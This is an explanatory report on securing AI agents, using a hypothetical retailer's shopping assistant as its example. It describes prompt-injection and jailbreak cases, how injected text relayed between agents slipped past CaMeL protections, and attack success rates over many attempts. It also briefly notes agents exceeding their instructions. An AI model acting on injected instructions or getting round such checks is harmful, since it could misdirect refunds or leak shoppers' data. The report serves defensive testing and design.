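A hostile review can't add a step to the program, so it can't make the agent look up the shopper's past orders. It can still corrupt the summary, for example by inserting the number of a fake refund line. If the program contains a choice, such as whether to email a warning about bad reviews, the hostile review can also influence that choice.

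Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used injection benchmark, so that a coordinating agent passes work to specialist agents. The table shows the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the injection succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
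| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that still worked when each agent used CaMeL all exploited the same weakness. One agent treated a web page as untrusted data but copied part of it into a message to a second agent. The second agent then planned its actions as if the whole message were a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents that use CaMeL if at least one tool returns untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool.

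The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. A planning model has to write its program before reading any data, so it fails when the right next step depends on what a document contains. Developers also have to document exactly what each tool returns.

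For the newest models in the table, this drawback came with almost no gain in measured security, because the attacks rarely worked on them anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark, since large tests with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model they covered. CaMeL has the advantage that its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

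A partial copy of CaMeL can easily lose that advantage. *INFUSE* tested Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, and a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the share of completed tasks by 64 to 75% on three of the four models measured. The simplified control checked only certain commands and left out CaMeL's separate planning program, so its result is weak evidence about the full design.

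### Results for models released in 2026

The security firm Gray Swan runs a prompt injection benchmark that has been used to test models from several developers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak test of one configuration doesn't show how well the other would do.

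Results for one model can vary greatly with how people use it. VentureBeat compared figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The retailer would therefore need figures for an assistant with tools and permissions like its own. Developers also report results differently, so OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for hacking requests can't be compared with Anthropic's injection rates.

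Developers sometimes have to respond to a particular jailbreak after release, such as the technique against Fable 5 that prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to a known technique, and an attacker would presumably try a different one.

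People may also disagree about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its point is fair, since an answer on a forbidden subject isn't necessarily dangerous.

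### Why a low success rate can mislead

Suppose each injection attempt against the retailer's assistant has a 0.2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

A program can send 500 messages in minutes, and a seller can post hostile text on hundreds of product pages. If one success is enough to steal a valuable password, an attacker with that many attempts will probably succeed.

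Real attack attempts are rarely independent. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The difference is probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Once attacks have succeeded in the easy scenarios, further attempts mostly go to those where every attack fails. In an extreme case, a 0.2% success rate could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario in 500 and never in the others, so repeating them would not raise the rate.

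Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal may do better on the 50th attempt than on the first, as the adaptive attacks on the twelve defences showed. A jailbreak that works once may also work for thousands of people who copy it. The retailer can reduce the number of attempts by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers, but suspensions don't stop honest shoppers' assistants from repeatedly reading a hostile review.

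A success rate is therefore useful only when reported with the number of attempts and an explanation of what counts as an attempt. The number of tests a release needs depends on the same two things.

### A robust model or a safe system?

OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. This supports the advice of Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's list, to enforce limits that hold even when an attack on the model succeeds. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds only up to a limit enforced by fixed rules, Blockchain News reports. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url. When the agent is about to send data from a conversation to a third party, Safe Url either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

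*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies this principle in the operating system. seL4 is a kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access. The experiment starts with a model that an attacker has already fooled. Each tool has its own channel, and the kernel lets the agent use only the channels it has permission for. The model still has the full list of tools and can try to call a forbidden one, but the kernel won't pass the call on. The retailer's assistant for parcel questions would have no channel to the refund tool, regardless of any instructions in a review.

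Limits on tools work best when the harm comes from an action. They don't help against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself, so developers have to rely on training and classifiers for those. They also can't stop an assistant from recommending bad shoes or repeating a fake phone number because of something in a review, since recommending products and giving out phone numbers are part of its job.

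The strongest argument for a robust model is that people want agents to do open-ended work. An agent handling a customer complaint has to read the emails before it knows which tools it needs, so a plan fixed in advance would often fail. Every permission the operator adds to make the agent more useful also increases the harm a successful injection can do. Better training lets an operator grant such permissions with less risk, but at 500 attempts even a 0.2% failure rate is too high for an irreversible action.

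The retailer could therefore match the safeguards on each of its assistant's tasks to the damage a mistake would cause. The assistant could read reviews and answer questions freely, protected mainly by training and classifiers. Ordinary code would restrict the lookup tool to the logged-in shopper's orders and refunds to the card that paid. A fooled model could then give a shopper bad advice, but it couldn't send her money to someone else or reveal another customer's address.

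## Building security controls into engineering work

A rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase helps shoppers only if someone at the retailer codes it, tests it, and rechecks it after every update. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), usually called SP 800-218A, adapts NIST's general guide to secure software for AI development. It is a table of tasks, each with a priority and advice specific to AI.

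Booth and colleagues divide the work among the organisation that produces a model, the one that builds a system around it, and the one that buys the system. The retailer builds a system on someone else's model, and the smaller shops buy it. A contract can state who performs each task and how they will show that they have done it.

Booth and colleagues left deployment and operation out of the scope of SP 800-218A. Chuvakin and Stone cover more of the lifecycle in *SAIF in the real world*, which applies Google's framework to six stages, from choosing a problem to monitoring the finished model. Neither guide has a separate stage for retirement, although Chuvakin and Stone want data deletion rules in place from the start.

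### From design to retirement

The table shows one way the retailer could divide the work. The last column gives the closest tasks in SP 800-218A.

| Stage | Who leads | Record | What blocks progress | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Product owner, with a security engineer | Assets, attackers, controls, accepted risks | A tool that moves money or data has no stated limit | PW.1 |
| Intake of data and models | Data engineer | Source, licence and fingerprint of each file | A signature fails, or a file has no entry | PW.3, PW.4 |
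| Build | Platform engineer | List of components, signed build record | A component has no fixed version, or the code contains a password | PO.5, PS.1, PS.3 |
| Tests | Testers who did not build the system | Attempts, successes, attacker's budget, harmless requests refused | A result misses a limit set beforehand | PW.8 |
| Release gate | A named manager outside the product team | Signed decision, with an expiry date for each exception | A record is missing, or a serious flaw is open | PO.4, PW.2 |
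| Staged rollout | Operations engineer | Version, share of traffic, alarms | An alarm passes its threshold | Out of scope |
| Monitoring | Security analyst | Logs, alerts and what came of them | Logging fails, which halts further rollout | RV.1 |
| Incident response | Incident lead | Timeline, evidence, cause | Nobody has confirmed that the attacker is out | RV.2, RV.3 |
| Retirement | Owner of the model | Deleted copies, revoked keys | A copy or key is unaccounted for | Out of scope |

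#### Design

Chuvakin and Stone begin with what the system will do, because the same flaw is more serious in some uses than in others. They imagine an assistant for new employees, a public chatbot, and "SupportBot 3000", an online shop's agent that can cancel orders and buy replacements. All three are vulnerable to prompt injection, but it matters most for SupportBot 3000 because that agent can act on the hidden instructions.

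The retailer's threat model should therefore list the assistant's tools as well as its attackers. A useful entry lists a threat, a control against it, a test of that control and the person responsible. For example, someone who can write product reviews must not be able to trigger a refund to a new card. The payment code enforces this rule, testers try to break it with hostile reviews before each release, and the head of payments is responsible for it. Booth and colleagues also suggest checking that the model doesn't make significant security decisions without a person involved.

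A team can compare its draft with Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, which has 13 questions and matches the answers to the 15 risks in SAIF. For instance, a company that builds agents has to consider prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data and unintended actions. A company without a complete inventory of its models and datasets is more exposed to data poisoning, tampering and model theft, since it can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. Google doesn't collect the answers and presents the assessment as a way to start conversations.

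#### Intake and build

Before using an outside model, the retailer checks its signature, as it would for any download. Booth and colleagues extend these checks to the datasets, the settings, and any reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. They accept that some data has no known origin, and ask developers to record which data that is. A gate can enforce this by blocking unrecorded data until someone writes down the risk. Blocking all data of unknown origin would rule out most web text.

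A company that rents a model can't inspect the model's files, but it can test the answers. Zhou and colleagues describe model equality testing, which compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of changes to a model with a median probability of 77.4%, so a single test can miss a substitution. If the weights are secret, the company can only compare today's answers with those it saved when the contract began. This would show that the model had changed, but not whether it was originally the promised model.

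During the build, the main task is to limit who and what can reach each part. Booth and colleagues recommend storing weights apart from training data, giving people only indirect access to the weights, and continuously searching the development environment for plain-text passwords. They also suggest considering a ban on all human access to the weights. Stronger measures, such as approval by several people or machines with no network connection, should be proportionate to the risk. The retailer might require two people to approve any export of its adapted weights, but an isolated network would cost more than those weights are worth.

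#### Release and rollout

The manager who approves a release should not be the one who promised its launch date. SP 800-218A recommends design review by a qualified person who did not work on the design, and the same principle suits the final decision. The manager can grant an exception, such as allowing a release with a known minor flaw, but should record the reason and an end date, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent without one.

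The retailer then sends a small share of its traffic to the new version, say 1% of 200,000 daily requests, or 2,000 a day. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would appear about twice a day. The chance of seeing no case is 13.5% on the first day and 0.25% over three days, though somebody still has to recognise the fault when it appears. A staged rollout is much less reliable at exposing attacks, because an attacker may not try the new version until everyone has it.

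#### Incidents

Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and suggest that a company be ready to continue without the model. The retailer could build a switch for each tool, so that an engineer can disable refunds and leave parcel tracking on. It could also keep an ordinary web form for looking up orders. Before restoring an old version, the incident lead should save the context, the tool calls and the exact versions in use, because the hostile text may be hard to find again.

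NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement. The agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work, which makes as much sense after an attack.

Much of the official advice on AI incidents is still in preparation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists future work, including updating NIST's general guidelines on incident response and clarifying the respective responsibilities of model developers, companies that deploy models, and users. Until then, the retailer's contract with its model supplier has to specify details such as who calls whom, and how soon.

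#### Retirement

When the retailer replaces its assistant, the old system still has working passwords and weights that someone could steal. The model's owner first revokes the old system's credentials, including the database password and any keys held by suppliers, and closes its API address. The owner then uses the inventory to find every copy of the weights, including those on test machines, in backups and in the cloud host's storage. If the retailer encrypted the files, destroying all copies of the encryption key makes any forgotten file unreadable, unless an engineer saved it without encryption.

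Suppliers should confirm in writing that they have deleted their copies, although Notion's experience with Fireworks shows that such a confirmation can be wrong. The retailer should keep the list of fingerprints, which takes up almost no space and contains none of the weights. If a file appears for sale a year later, the retailer can use the list to check whether the file is its model.

### Setting a security test

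A test with no successful attacks does not prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

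| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Three hundred attempts with no successes therefore support only an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. The row for 129 corresponds to the browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If each scenario had been one independent attempt, the result would be compatible with a success rate of 2%. A single success raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or about 1.6% for 300 attempts.

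The retailer should work backwards from the harm it wants to prevent to the number of test attempts it needs. If it wants an attacker with 500 tries to have at most a 5% chance of causing a fraudulent refund, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.01%. Showing this would take some 29,000 test attempts without a success. Restricting refunds to the original card with ordinary code takes less work, and a programmer can check the code by reading it.

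#### What the rule assumes

The formula applies to independent attempts, but attacks in a test set are often variations on one another. If testers write 30 different attacks and reword each one ten times, they have 300 attempts but perhaps only 30 independent ones. The upper bound could then be as high as 9.5%. Testers should report both counts.

The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. An adaptive attacker may succeed far more often.

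Rerunning a failed test can make the result meaningless. If attacks on an assistant succeed 0.5% of the time, it has a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no successes in 300 attempts. If the team can run the test five times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 72% with no change to the assistant. The retailer should set the number of attempts and the limit on successful attacks before the first run. After a failure, the team should change something and test it with new attacks.

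A system that refuses everything would pass any of these tests, so the testers also need to send harmless requests. If the assistant answers 1,000 ordinary questions about parcels and returns without refusing any, the rate of mistaken refusals for such questions is probably below 0.3%. The sample should include awkward questions, such as one from a shopper who quotes a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine.

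### Red teams and stale tests

A test that uses a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to pass over time, even if the system becomes no safer. Developers adjust their filters until the known attacks fail, and published attacks may end up in a model's training data. Meanwhile, attackers invent new methods. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight prompt injection defences tested, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each. They recommend giving testers full knowledge of the defence and reporting how much computing power and how many queries an attack used.

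NIST (2026) offers theoretical support for regular retesting. In June it announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and concluded that AI security should move to continuous monitoring and updating.

Old attacks can show whether an update has reintroduced a known vulnerability. The retailer can run them automatically on every build and stop the build if any attack succeeds. It should not treat a clean run as evidence that the model can resist new attacks.

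Automated red teams use programs or other AI models to generate attacks. They can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them exactly on two versions of a system, so they are good for measuring change. However, they tend to try variations of known methods, and they depend on automatic judges, which can make mistakes.

Human red teams are slower and more expensive, but people can notice that a refund rule has a loophole or that two harmless tools are dangerous together. A test by three employees in one afternoon would be much weaker than the competition that Nasr and colleagues held. A human team's result is also harder to repeat, because its members learn as they go. The retailer can turn each successful attack into an automated test and use the next exercise to look for other weaknesses.

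An AI red team can do damage if it reaches the wrong system. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using one only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. The retailer should therefore test on a copy of the assistant with invented customers, fake payment cards and no working passwords.

SP 800-218A calls for retesting when a developer retrains a model or adds new data sources. For a system in operation, the retailer also needs to test again after:

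- a new tool or wider permissions for an existing one
- a change to the system prompt, the memory or the documents the assistant can search
- an update to the inference server or to a filter
- an unexplained change in a rented model's answers
- publication of an attack that could work on the system
- an incident or near miss

The amount of testing can depend on the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt might require only the automated tests, but adding a refund tool calls for human testers to try to attack it. The retailer should also have testers attack the system at fixed intervals, because attackers can improve while the system stays the same.

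### Switching to a new base model

Suppose a better open-weight model comes out and the retailer wants to build its assistant on it. The new model takes up 250 gigabytes instead of 1 terabyte, accepts photographs as well as text, and needs a newer inference server.

| Control | What the retailer has to do again |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Add photographs, which can contain written instructions, and the new supplier |
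| Model intake | Check the signature, licence and origin, and scan the files |
| Sales records for fine-tuning | Confirm that the fingerprints still match, then repeat the training on the new model |
| Inference server | Check its components for known flaws and confirm that only the retailer's machines can connect |
| Lookup and refund limits | Run the automated tests, since the code has not changed |
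| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Run all the old attacks, then have people and programs develop new ones |
| Harmless requests | Repeat in full, because the new model may refuse different things |
| Filters that read the model's internal numbers | Train them again and set new thresholds |
| Limits on outgoing data | Recalculate them for the smaller file |
| Checks for altered answers | Save new reference answers and measure the new rate of rounding errors |
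| Staged rollout | Start again with a small share of traffic |
| Old model | Keep one protected copy for an agreed period, then retire it |

Some of these steps are easy to miss. With bandwidth limited to 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy the old model but only 5.6 hours to copy the new one, so the security team would have much less time to react. Filters that use the model's internal numbers are also unlikely to work on a new model, because the same numbers have different meanings there.

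The limits on tools need the least work. They don't depend on how the model behaves, so the retailer only has to confirm that the new assistant still calls the database through the same restricted code. This is a practical reason to put protection outside the model, which the retailer might replace every few months. The fraud classifier is a separate system and needs no retest unless the new inference server also runs it.

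The retailer may find that the new model is better with customers but worse at resisting prompt injection. At the release gate, the retailer then has to compare the two versions as complete systems. A model with weaker resistance may be acceptable if it can only read reviews but unacceptable if it has access to email.

### When one control weakens another

Booth and colleagues recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs. The retailer needs these logs to detect extraction, but they also contain shoppers' addresses, complaints and occasionally passwords. An intruder may gain more from two years of conversations than from the model's weights.

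Keeping query logs for only a short time protects shoppers, but it also helps patient attackers. Suppose a dishonest shop collects 2,000 answers from the retailer's model at 20 a day, which takes 100 days. If the retailer deletes its logs after two weeks, an analyst will never see more than 280 of those queries at once, and they may look like ordinary business.

The retailer could keep the full text of each query for two weeks and a numerical summary of it for a year. The summaries would let it measure how similar a customer's questions were over that year, but they are not anonymous. Zhou and colleagues' review includes three studies in which researchers recovered text from the numerical form in which storage services hold it. Keeping only daily counts by customer and topic would reveal much less but would miss an attacker whose topics look normal.

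No retention period satisfies every purpose, so the threat model should record the chosen period and the reason for it. The retailer can reduce the conflict by removing passwords and card numbers before it writes a log, encrypting the logs with a separate key, and requiring anyone who reads a conversation to give a reason each time. It can also plant a fake password in the logs, as Dragos did in its test prompts.

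Security controls can also delay urgent repairs. The full set of tests and a three-day rollout would have left the retailer exposed to the LMDeploy flaw, which someone tried to exploit within 13 hours of its publication. The retailer needs a faster route for such repairs that runs the signature check and automated tests before release and the remaining checks afterwards. Only a few people should be able to approve its use, since an attacker with a malicious update would also claim that it was urgent.

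A saved earlier version makes recovery faster, but it is another set of weights to guard, and it still has every flaw that the new version fixed. An intruder who can force a return to the old version can bring those flaws back. The retailer should mark versions with serious flaws so that restoring them requires the same approval as a new release.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, requires high-risk AI systems to resist poisoned data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

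| Duty | Applies from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Article 15, for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

Article 15 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable nine days before the article was due to take effect for those uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new date for regulated products.

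Providers of the most advanced models had a year to comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act before it became enforceable. According to the European Commission, most of them have signed a code of practice that sets out how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order changes. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

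Neither article is likely to bind the retailer directly. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, and it does not list shopping assistants. If the retailer also used a model to score job applications, that model would count as high-risk. Article 55 applies to the company that supplies a sufficiently large base model, so the retailer can at least ask its supplier what tests it ran.

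NIST's guidance is voluntary, and most of its newer work on AI security is unfinished. Its recent documents call AI "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term. The new term doesn't limit the guidance to very advanced systems.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will select controls from the agency's large general catalogue for five situations, including a company that adapts a language model and one that runs a single agent. These overlays would suit the retailer well, but so far NIST has published only a concept paper and, for predictive systems such as the fraud classifier, an annotated outline.

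*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, adding AI considerations to NIST's existing framework for managing cyber risk, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Participants at a January 2026 workshop asked for consistent terms and more specific guidance, and NIST plans to use their comments in the next draft. In November, NIST also published a draft update of its taxonomy of attacks, now focused on agents, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026).

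The retailer therefore has a finished 2024 guide to development and several drafts about operation. It has little reason to wait for the final versions, because basic measures such as narrow permissions and fixed software versions are unlikely to change.

### What companies do in practice

Surveys suggest that many companies started with few defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) found that 25 of the 28 organisations interviewed lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. Both studies came before companies began to use agents widely, and neither sample represents all companies that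 use AI.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure is evidence that these controls work only if a smaller share of the organisations without an AI breach lacked them.

These surveys record what people say their employers do. Someone has to test a control to find out whether it works, as Dragos did with the "zero data retention" flag. The LiteLLM attack was an unplanned test of another routine control, fixing component versions, which protected users of the official Docker image.

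Research on defences has a similar gap. Eight of the 20 defences of model behaviour in Zhou and colleagues' review had not been tested, even partially, against adaptive attackers. A company could adopt one of these and truthfully report that it had a published defence in place.

#### A gate for a whole company

Release gates usually apply to one product, but a developer can also pause work on its next model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research but has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

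In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a small fraction of the six weeks.

This estimate is about timing and doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic will be in January. A six-week delay could be well worthwhile if the company uses it to close a route to its model weights, but it could achieve little if the same weaknesses remain. Running the same break-in test before and after the delay would measure any improvement in security better than the length of the delay does. The decision does show, as a written policy cannot, that a leading developer will delay its most important project partly for security.

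### Do checklists improve security?

Security engineers often complain that checklists produce paperwork. A team under pressure does the minimum needed to tick the box, and managers then believe the system is secure. For example, Google's self-assessment links the risk that altered inputs will fool a model to a single question, whether the organisation performs adversarial testing and training. A team that ran one old set of attacks could answer yes. A long list can also distract teams from the few controls that matter most, and attackers can look for weaknesses it doesn't cover.

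Booth and colleagues share some of this concern. They describe SP 800-218A as "not a checklist to follow" and expect each organisation to choose tasks according to its own risks. But a team can misuse this freedom by deciding that whatever it finds inconvenient does not apply.

Defenders of checklists reply that many successful attacks exploit well-known omissions. In the breaches of October 2026, intruders found passwords in logs and keys with unnecessary permissions, and a short checklist would have covered both. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic security controls, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference probably arises because careful companies are more likely to seek the certificate.

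Both sides could agree on a list that requires results. A team can easily write "We have an incident plan," and the statement remains true even after everyone named in the plan has left. The retailer could instead require an engineer to revoke a working supplier key in a drill each quarter and record how many minutes it took and what stopped working. The team could still cheat, but it would have to falsify a measurement, which the next drill might expose.
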